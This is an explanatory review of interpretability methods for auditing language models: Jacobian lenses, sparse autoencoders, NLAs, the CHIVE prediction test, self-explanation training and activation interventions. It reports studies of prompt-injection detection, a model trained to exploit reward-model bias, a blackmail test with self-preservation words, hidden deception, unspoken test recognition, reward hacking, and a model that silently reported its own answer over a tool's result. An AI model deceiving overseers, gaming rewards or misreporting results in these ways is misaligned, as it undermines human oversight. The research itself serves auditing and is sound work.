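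He predicts that the lens will be moderately useful for auditing Google's Gemini models, mainly by raising considerations he might have missed. He does not expect it to reliably flag everything important, and he would not be surprised if it failed to help in a given investigation. He also expects many false positives, some from errors in the method and some from people misreading the words. He says that basically no existing interpretability technique meets a higher standard.

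These expectations arise partly because the lens relies on single tokens and on averages over many prompts, and because the model does not always use its working memory. Nanda would therefore use the lens early in an investigation, for exploration, and treat a striking result as some evidence, but not conclusive. He thinks the lens is less useful for validating hypotheses and would like more data on its false positives.

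Two of the paper's practical examples impressed Nanda most. One concerns prompt injection, in which someone tries to hijack a model by planting text in the material it reads. Dehaene and colleagues report that when the model received fabricated search results, the lens returned words such as "fake", "poison" and "injection", which the model did not necessarily write in its answer. Nanda writes that it would not have occurred to him on a first reading that the model suspected an injection. In the other example, the lens returned "reward" and "bias" for the model that researchers had trained to exploit reward model bias. Many researchers had taken a while to work out what was wrong with that model. Nanda is less sure that this result would carry over to ordinary models, because this kind of training may make a model represent the trained topic all the time.

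He found the remaining examples less convincing:

- *A blackmail test.* Words about blackmail, self-preservation and things being fake appeared unexpectedly, and he sees no great alternative explanation for them. He doubts that the evidence is yet strong enough for confident conclusions about whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it.
- *Hidden deception.* He calls the results circumstantial evidence that monitoring for deception with the lens could work, but suspects there would be a lot of false positives.
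- *Emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. He thinks this is easy to detect anyway.
- *An AI agent that carries out audits.* The lens helped the agent moderately more than SAEs did and about as much as NLAs in some settings. It did much worse on language switching and on reward hacking, which means gaming a training objective. The reference answers came partly from NLAs, so Nanda is not certain that they are correct.

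If the lens showed signs of test recognition during an evaluation, Nanda would be "a moderate amount" more confident that the model had recognised the test. He therefore treats the lens as some evidence as well as a source of ideas.

The compute these tools require also affects how researchers can use them. Nanda reports that a lens averaged over 10 prompts works almost as well as one averaged over 1,000. NLAs take far more compute to run, and Anthropic considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring while a model is training.

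In Nanda's own replication, a J-lens suggested a hypothesis that the researchers then tested. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he built the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the lens returned tokens meaning "what does this mean". The researchers suspected that the model was working out what kind of text it was reading. The lens also returned these tokens for crossword clues, wordplay and gibberish, but much less often for Wikipedia articles. When the researchers pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model recognised puns less often. In one hand-picked example, it answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with a list of the benefits of boiled eggs. Nanda calls the results preliminary because the tokens may indicate only that the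 model is confused.

### Sparse autoencoders for finding unknown concepts

SAEs have done badly on some tasks and well on others. Across 113 tasks of detecting a given concept in text, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on the activations. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so it offers no obvious advantage to someone who already knows what to look for, but it can help someone who doesn't by supplying a list of candidate concepts. They add that an unreliable feature does less damage in discovery, where a later test can expose the error, than in detection, where the error goes straight into the result. On this argument, an SAE would be a poor basis for a deception monitor, which looks for a concept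 chosen in advance.

Their case for discovery relies on two studies, one of which is their own. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many clicks a headline gets. They trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts, and selected 20 features that predicted the outcome. A language model then labelled each feature from examples. One resulting hypothesis was that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks.

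A feature may predict clicks even though its label does not, because the label describes the feature imperfectly. Movva and colleagues put a limit on this loss, which they call a triangle inequality. Let $Z$ be 1 if the feature is active on a text and 0 otherwise, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the text contains the concept named in the label, and let $Y$ be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The separation score measures how well the label predicts the outcome:

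$$S(\hat{Z}) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat{Z}=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat{Z}=0]\,\big|$$

$S(Z)$ is the same score for the feature. Precision is how often the feature is active when the concept is present, and recall is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. The proposition is then

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall}, \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\, \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

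If the label closely matches the feature and the feature is closely related to the outcome, the label must also be related to the outcome. Suppose a feature is active on 5 per cent of headlines and separates their outcomes by 0.30. If the label has a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.90, $\delta$ is about 0.11, so the label must separate outcomes by at least 0.19. If the precision is only 0.70, $\delta$ rises to about 0.32, and the proposition no longer guarantees that the label separates outcomes at all.

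The guarantee is weak at the error rates that Movva and colleagues report. Their labels had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.84. If the same figure held across all headlines, $\delta$ would be at least 0.16 for a typical feature. But 14 of their 15 significant headline hypotheses had separation scores between 0.09 and 0.16. The proposition explains why the method makes sense, but researchers still need to test each label separately.

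They ran those tests on texts they had set aside. Of 60 hypotheses about headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 of 60 for any of three rival methods. The best version of their own method without an SAE produced 30 significant hypotheses. This is good evidence that SAEs can suggest hypotheses worth testing. A quarter of the suggestions failed, but this did little harm because the data included the clicks, ratings and party memberships needed to check them. An auditor who wants to know why a model refused a request has no comparable data for checking an explanation.

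A suggestion can do harm if people act on it before testing it. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to generate hypotheses about how a language model's play changed during training on the board game Diplomacy. Judges saw two excerpts from the games and guessed which came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them. Of 29 hypotheses built from groups of related features, 26 made language-model judges significantly more accurate.

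The results for people were much more mixed. A hypothesis about players dividing the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points. One about switching into foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, although a hypothesis on the same theme had raised the language-model judges' accuracy by 34 points. Several of the pairs people saw contained no foreign language. Yan and colleagues collected 277 responses on 18 hypotheses, or about 15 for each, so the individual figures are rough. Experts rated the 14 hypotheses from an ordinary language-model summary 0.90 out of 1 for helpfulness on average, but only 3 of them significantly helped the language-model judges.

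### Four cases in which an NLA pointed to a cause

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published four cases in which NLA descriptions suggested why a Claude model had behaved as it did. In the best-known case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, NLA descriptions from early in the prompt indicated that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that this happened before the prompt mentioned vodka, and changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not remove the association with Russian.

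The researchers suspected faulty training data, searched for it, and found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original language. The tool's descriptions were about the user, and the researchers made the connection to training data themselves, so the tool supplied only part of the hypothesis. Finding these examples strongly supports their explanation, though training a model without them would test more directly whether they caused the switching.

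In the second case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the tool returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's description suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on its own result. The researchers checked this explanation with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another on the way to an output, and Dubach reports that the graph confirmed it.

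The other two cases are planning in poetry, in the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, and what the researchers call answer thrashing. In answer thrashing, the model repeatedly gave a wrong answer to a problem even though its reasoning had reached the right one. The proposed cause was that it had memorised a wrong answer to the problem during training, which conflicted with the answer it worked out.

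### Could someone have guessed the causes?

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether researchers needed the NLA to think of these explanations. They wrote a description of each behaviour that left out the cause, and asked two older Claude models for their five best hypotheses. They repeated this ten times for each model and behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which guess, if any, matched the published cause. Both older models' training data ended before the NLA paper came out, so neither could have memorised its findings. The table shows how many of the ten samples had the published cause as the first guess, and how many had it among the first three.

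| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language switching | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreported tool result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning in poetry | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Even in the worst result, the model's first three guesses included the published cause in 6 of 10 samples. An auditor could therefore have got these hypotheses from an ordinary chatbot, without access to any activations. This seriously weakens the claim that NLAs are valuable mainly because they suggest explanations, since the four cases are among the few public examples of using them this way to debug a model.

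The test has weaknesses. Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, and their choice of details can hint at a cause. The poetry result may also reflect memory, because the earlier study of SAE-like features that Peng and colleagues cite reported planning in the same couplet in 2025. Four published successes are also a small sample, and their causes may be unusually simple.

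The NLA may still have helped by pointing to one explanation, where a list of guesses leaves the auditor with several. If it points to the right explanation more often than chance, it saves the auditor some tests. But it is then discriminating between hypotheses, which it is too unreliable to do according to the "generation only" argument. Karvonen and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should work on telling hypotheses apart. They expect that a leading language model could nearly always produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, though they did not measure this. Auditors also look for some explanations, such as test recognition, from the start, so when a tool's output suggests one of these, it adds support to an existing hypothesis.

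The guessing test does not apply when nobody has noticed the behaviour yet, because there is nothing to describe to a language model. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can help scan large numbers of transcripts for unusual outputs, or suggest what hidden habit researchers have trained into a model. Yan and colleagues found a signal that came before any visible problem when they compared two training runs, one of which later stalled. The two runs had similar rewards until about step 9, but a classifier using SAE features began to tell them apart at step 6. The difference came from a feature for correctly using the command that ends a phase of the game, a skill the stalled run never learned. They compared only two runs, and did so afterwards, so the result does not show how often such a signal would give a false warning.

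### Whether other methods can test a suggestion

For many behaviours, testing a hypothesis is cheap. In one case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. An AI agent traced this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt. When it changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. A typical investigation, with 10 to 15 edited prompts, cost about two dollars in fees for the investigating model. At that price, an auditor can afford to test many wrong hypotheses for each right one. But the agent formed its hypotheses without reading any activations, so researchers may not need an interpretability tool to suggest hypotheses when prompt edits can settle the question.

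The tools are most needed where no such test exists. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have recognised that it was being tested without saying so. It is hard to edit a prompt to remove only the signs of a test, or to write a realistic version of a dangerous situation. Anthropic has used interpretability tools on questions like this in its safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, mostly with warnings about how far to trust the results.

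Nanda wants reliable ways to verify hypotheses, and suggests using several unreliable techniques to confirm one another in the meantime. If the J-lens and an NLA agree about whether a model recognizes a test, he thinks this supports both "somewhat". But he expects the two to be correlated because both rely on how the model relates its activations to words, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods.

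## Whether tool outputs can tell a true explanation from a false one

If a chatbot can guess the cause of a behaviour within a few tries, the harder job is working out which guess is right. Interpretability tools would be worth using if they helped with that. Testing whether they help requires cases with a known answer, but the true cause of a model's behaviour is usually unknown. Researchers can, however, observe whether editing a prompt changes the behaviour, so they can test whether a tool's output helps someone predict the result of the edit.

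### Judging explanations by their predictions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this standard *counterfactual simulatability*. An explanation meets it if it lets a reader predict what the model would do with related inputs. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" too, and can check by asking it.

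To score an explanation $e$, Chen and colleagues collect a set $C^*$ of related questions to which the explanation implies an answer. If $h_e(x')$ is the answer a reader would infer for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the answer the model really gives, the explanation's precision is the fraction of questions on which the two agree:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\big]$$

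They applied this to GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations of their own answers. Precision was about 80 per cent on questions with two possible answers, and it was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, but then answered that it is not hard to find pork belly there. The explanation was factually correct, but it would have misled a reader about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

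### A mistake caused by two names

Karvonen and colleagues, whose guessing test cast doubt on the tools as a source of ideas, used the same standard to test whether the tools help in choosing between explanations. In their main example, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explains a 50-line animation script. One function in the script, `randomNum(max, min)`, takes a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With a `max` of 10 and a `min` of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma typically went through these steps correctly and then stated that the function returns 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses.

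An AI agent investigated by editing the prompt and collecting new responses after each edit:

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 87% |
| Names become `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` becomes `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` becomes `offset` | 7% |
| Names become `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Names become `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
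| Added comment on what each parameter does | 73% |
| Added request to look for bugs | 43% |

Renaming both parameters reduced the error to 1 response in 30. The results support the explanation that parameter names override Gemma's own arithmetic when together they suggest a lower and an upper limit. The error was just as common without the rest of the script, which is strong evidence against the idea that the rest of the script caused the error.

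The agent also rejected the idea that Gemma left a bug unmentioned in order to stay helpful, since the error remained in 43 per cent of responses after a request to find bugs. That rejection seems premature, because the request removed half of the errors, so either reluctance or a lack of careful checking probably played some part. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's written explanations to be partly wrong in this way, so they don't treat the explanations as correct answers and use only the measured effect of each edit.

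### How CHIVE collects claims with known answers

Karvonen and colleagues call their procedure CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

1. *Sample.* Run the model under study 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. *Screen.* Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and look for something unexpected that happens in at least 30 per cent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
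3. *Investigate.* Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects new responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question for every response.
4. *Verify.* Have an independent judge, also a language model, score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. A claim states that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count it as true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 points, count it as false if the shift was at most 15, and leave out everything in between. The gap is sensible because, with 30 responses on each side, chance alone can easily shift a rate by 10 points but hardly ever by 50. The false claims are also difficult, since the agent had selected each of those edits as promising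 enough to try. In the `randomNum` case, renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` gives a true claim, and removing the rest of the script gives a false one.

They then removed claims that had a vague mechanism, relied on an edit that changed several things at once, or had a result they could not reproduce. For Gemma-3-27B, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims. Language models carried out most of the process, but each claim's label depends on a count of responses, not on anyone's opinion of the explanation. A badly chosen yes-or-no question could still distort the count, and the judge checks for this among other faults.

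### The prediction test

Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. It did this once with the transcript alone and once with each of three tools. With a tool, it could make up to five calls before answering. It could ask the activation oracle questions about any stretch of the transcript. With the NLA or the SAE, it could choose up to 32 tokens per call. The NLA returned a description for each token, and the SAE returned the 15 most active features for each token.

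Karvonen and colleagues scored the predictions by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They repeated the test with two other companies' models as predictors:

| Evidence available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
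| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor. The NLA made Gemini's predictions much worse, which shows that more information of this kind can make a competent reader less accurate.

The result held up when the researchers varied the setup. Allowing Opus 2 to 10 tool calls, or 16 to 64 tokens per call, changed its AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004 compared with the transcript alone, and none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The tools also gave no benefit on a second target, Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, or on Gemma's full set of 4,433 claims. In case the predictor was using the tools badly, the researchers had another model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night rewriting the instructions and settings for each tool, but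 this didn't help either. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, and three of them on NLAs, so hostility towards the tools is an unlikely explanation for the result.

### Why the outputs did not help

Access to a tool reversed the predictor's verdict on 8 to 16 per cent of claims, depending on the tool and on whether the edit mattered. These reversals corrected about as many mistakes as they introduced.

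Karvonen and colleagues looked most closely at the NLA, because its descriptions are easier to read than lists of features. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The researchers had a language model search for explicit statements that one caused the other. It found such a statement for only 3 of the 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour (0.6 per cent). Searching the descriptions of every token, including those the predictor had not chosen, raised this only to 1.2 per cent.

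Weaker hints were more common. At least one turned up for 47 per cent of the claims whose edit mattered and for 30 per cent of those whose edit did not. Finding at least one therefore multiplies the odds that an edit matters by about 1.6, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 61 per cent. But the hints mostly repeated information already in the transcript, so adding them to the transcript-only prediction changed the AUROC by just 0.001.

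When the NLA changed the predictor's mind, it did so in more than 80 per cent of cases by persuading it that the edit would have no effect. As a result, accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that mattered and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that did not. Two of the published examples show how this can happen:

- Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma would stop doing so if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. No NLA description mentioned which models can generate text, so the predictor inferred that the reminder would change nothing. It was right.
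- Given the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", Gemma wrote a story about an actor's secret donations to charity. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" removed the charity theme. The NLA's description of "Crew" was a general one about a 1960s television show, so the predictor again inferred that the edit would change nothing. This time it was wrong.

The predictor drew the same inference in both cases from the absence of a cause in the tool's output. That inference is reliable only if the output usually includes a cause when there is one, and in these experiments it rarely did.

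An NLA's output can also point to the wrong cause. In one task, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore lowered, from 0.56 to 0.32, its probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour, but the change removed the behaviour completely.

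The NLA's descriptions also improved some predictions. Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code from a decompiler, a program that turns finished software back into readable code, as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor first attributed this to the surrounding decompiler output. But the descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation and never mentioned decompilers, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the association and would repeat it without the context. The predictor correctly raised its probability that Gemma would do so from 0.25 to 0.72.

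Karvonen and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the causal link is usually missing. One is that activations do not contain it. An activation results from what the model computed for one prompt, whereas a causal claim is about what the model would have computed for a different one. Finding that out may require studying the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training. Another possible reason is that activations do contain the link but current tools fail to extract it, in which case training the tools on data like CHIVE's might help. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

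### Whether the result applies to safety questions

Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions without a tool, by making the edit and observing the result. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a proxy for questions that have no known answers, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. Nobody can measure a tool's reliability on those questions directly, so the best alternative is to measure it on questions of the same kind that do have known answers. Success would be a reason to trust the tool somewhat more in the harder cases, and the researchers regard failure as a bad sign.

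The argument is strong for claims about causes but weaker for claims about what a model represents. In every CHIVE question, the suspected cause is part of the prompt or of a proposed edit to it, which gives a reader of the transcript a large advantage. A model's suspicion that it is being tested may leave no trace in the transcript, and a tool that does badly on CHIVE might still detect it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that CHIVE is a good proxy only to the extent that the two kinds of case overlap. They also point out that many of their questions depend on how the model interprets its input, as with the charitable reading of "Gave The Crew".

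But auditors usually go beyond claims about what a model represents, and these results give no reason to think that reading an NLA's description helps establish that a model refused a request *because* it recognised a test.

The predictors in the study could read activations but not change them, because changing them could come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The study therefore does not show what a tool can do when combined with interventions. It also covered only three tools, all of which read activations, and did not include the Jacobian lens. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers planted in a model, perhaps because a planted behaviour shows up as a concept with no source in the prompt. The cause of a naturally occurring behaviour is usually visible in the prompt, among many other things that might have caused it.

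The best achievable score is also unknown. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them, and if 0.81 is already close to the maximum, even an excellent tool could add little. The researchers partly addressed this concern with the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B by keeping only the claims on which the transcript-only predictor was unsure. This lowered the predictor's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.78, leaving more room for improvement, but the tools still gave no benefit.

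### Models trained to predict their own behaviour

A model might have knowledge of itself that an outside reader lacks. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 CHIVE claims each. Each model saw one of its own transcripts, followed by a claim about an edit, and learned to answer yes or no. On investigations kept out of the training data, both models improved greatly and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the transcript. On the unfiltered claims, they scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus. So a trained model can do a little better than a strong outside reader, at least on the claims with vaguer mechanisms.

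The improvement carried over to a different task, which is unusual for this kind of training. Most earlier work trained and tested models on planted hints, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and success with these hints can be misleading. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that helped another model predict their answers. This raised the score for detecting a hint's influence by 35 points, but predictions about more general variations of a question improved by only 2 points. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained on varied, naturally occurring behaviours, and predictions about hints improved as well.

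Training models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false. Accurate open explanations would be more useful than yes-or-no answers because they could name a cause the reader had not thought of, whereas a yes-or-no answer requires someone to propose the edit first.

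None of this shows whether the trained models were consulting their own internals or had only learned from the examples how a model like them tends to behave. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised a test to distinguish these possibilities. They trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour, then compared how well the two predicted the first model's behaviour in new cases. If the first model does better, it may have *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks.

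Findings conflict on whether a model can describe its own behaviour better than another model can. Binder and colleagues asked for simple properties of short answers, such as the second letter. Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. The advantage disappeared when they asked whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer, with Llama scoring 74.5 per cent and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did find a large advantage with hints. Qwen3-8B described the effect of removing a hint on its own answers exactly right in 83.4 per cent of cases, compared with 58.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same data about Qwen. Karvonen and colleagues tested versions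 of the same two models on CHIVE claims about themselves and each other, and found no advantage for either.

They are unsure why their result differs. Privileged access may be fragile, or a model may need more examples to learn its general tendencies across varied tasks before self-knowledge can add anything. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also gives a reason to doubt the positive results, which is that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ, for example in their training data. One of Li and colleagues' own experiments fits this explanation. In describing features inside Llama-3.1-8B, that model scored 76.2 out of 100, its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B, which is built differently, scored 70.3. If a close relative does just as well, the advantage comes from similarity, and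 an outsider could get it by using a similar enough model. Barez and colleagues cite another negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'.

The best evidence that self-reports can follow a model's real behaviour comes from *Introspective Coupling* (2026), in which Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain how removing a cue from the prompt would affect its answers. The explanations used for training were based on the model's behaviour before training. A penalty discouraged that behaviour from changing, but it still shifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79, 82 and 63 per cent of cases on three tasks, although training had rewarded only the old explanations.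 Memorising the training data would not easily explain this. Without the penalty, the effect reversed. However, all three tasks involve a single known cue, and prediction did not improve when Karvonen and colleagues added a similar penalty to their training.

A safety claim based on a model's account of itself needs outside evidence, even if the model is well trained. Li and colleagues write that people must always check such accounts with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

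### Explanations that models give without special training

Ordinary self-explanations can help prediction too, at least on simpler tasks. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models yes-or-no decisions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked for an explanation of each. Other models then predicted the decision on a similar profile that differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

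$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) measures how much of the possible improvement in accuracy is achieved. If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, or 33 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of profiles, the 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time, which is why *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against judging an explanation by a single run. Mayne and colleagues estimate that even someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would score only 78 per cent. Its explanations scored 36 per cent, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

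Most of the benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the Qwen 3 models, it fell from 34.2 to 31.2 per cent. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But plausible explanations from other models produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so better prediction is weak evidence that an explanation came from the model's internals.

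Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit on CHIVE claims, where the untrained models' explanations did not help any of five predictors. The researchers suggest the tasks may explain the difference, because a decision about a short profile involves a handful of listed factors, while their cases are odd mistakes in long, open-ended conversations. Safety investigations look more like the second kind of task.

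Averages also hide the misleading explanations, which would worry an auditor most. In Mayne and colleagues' study, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The models in these experiments also had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations from a model with such an incentive would be as informative.

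## What changing a model's internals can prove

The tools in Karvonen and colleagues' prediction test could only read activations. Researchers who can also change activations can test causal claims more directly. These experiments give the best available evidence about causes inside a model, but they are easy to overinterpret.

### Ablation, steering and patching

*Ablation* removes part of a model's computation. Researchers run the model on a prompt, replace one component's output with a neutral value, run the later layers on the result, and compare the final output with the normal one. The component may be an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP, which processes each token's activation separately. The neutral value may be zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt. Researchers can also ablate a single direction by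 subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it.

*Steering* replaces a model's activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction that researchers think represents a concept. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the activation away from the concept.

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe three runs:

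1. The clean run uses the original prompt, and researchers save its activations.
2. The corrupt run uses a version of the prompt without the information under study.
3. The patched run repeats the clean or the corrupt run with one activation copied in from the other.

To test whether a component is *necessary* for a behaviour, researchers copy its corrupt activation into the clean run and check whether the behaviour weakens. They test whether the component is *sufficient* by copying its clean activation into the corrupt run and checking whether that alone restores the behaviour.

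Barez and colleagues turn both ideas into scores. Let $M$ measure the behaviour, for instance as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and let $S$ be the component or group of components under study:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S\text{ ablated})}{M(\text{normal})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{everything except } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{normal})}$$

Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests normally, 20 per cent with $S$ ablated, and 40 per cent with everything except $S$ ablated. The necessity of $S$ is then 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, and its sufficiency is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

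A cause can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, either "this is a test" or "this would kill people" might be enough on its own to make a model refuse. Ablation alone would miss such a cause, because the model would still refuse due to the other one. If the model refuses only when both are present, ablating either one stops the refusal, but neither one produces it alone.

Necessity also means little without *specificity*, the share of an intervention's total effect that falls on the behaviour being studied. If ablating $S$ lowers refusals by 60 percentage points and accuracy on ordinary questions by 40, the specificity is 0.6. This figure depends on which other behaviours the researchers measure, and it is always 1 if they measure no others.

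For patching, researchers often report how far the patched output moved from one run's result towards the other's. Take the prompts about the capitals of France and Italy, and let $M$ be the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". Suppose $M$ is −4 on the French prompt, 6 on the Italian prompt, and 3 when researchers copy one Italian activation into the French run:

$$\text{patching score} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{French}}}{M_{\text{Italian}} - M_{\text{French}}} = \frac{3 - (-4)}{6 - (-4)} = 0.7$$

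The activation moved the output 70 per cent of the way from Paris to Rome. Barez and colleagues point out that the score is unreliable when the two runs hardly differ. If $M$ were 2.0 on one prompt and 2.1 on the other, a patched value of 2.5 would give a score of 5. One remedy is a version of the score that stays between 0 and 1.

### Swapping a concept that the model never writes

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how an intervention can test an interpretability tool's output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens returned "spider" at the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's answer, 8. This reading alone doesn't show that the model used the concept to reach that answer.

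To find out, they exchanged "spider" for "ant" inside the model. Each word has its own lens direction, $v_s$ for "spider" and $v_a$ for "ant". The researchers calculated how much of each direction the activation contained, $c_s$ and $c_a$, and exchanged the two amounts:

$$h' = h + (c_a - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_a)\,v_a$$

If the activation contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap would leave it with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The swap left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

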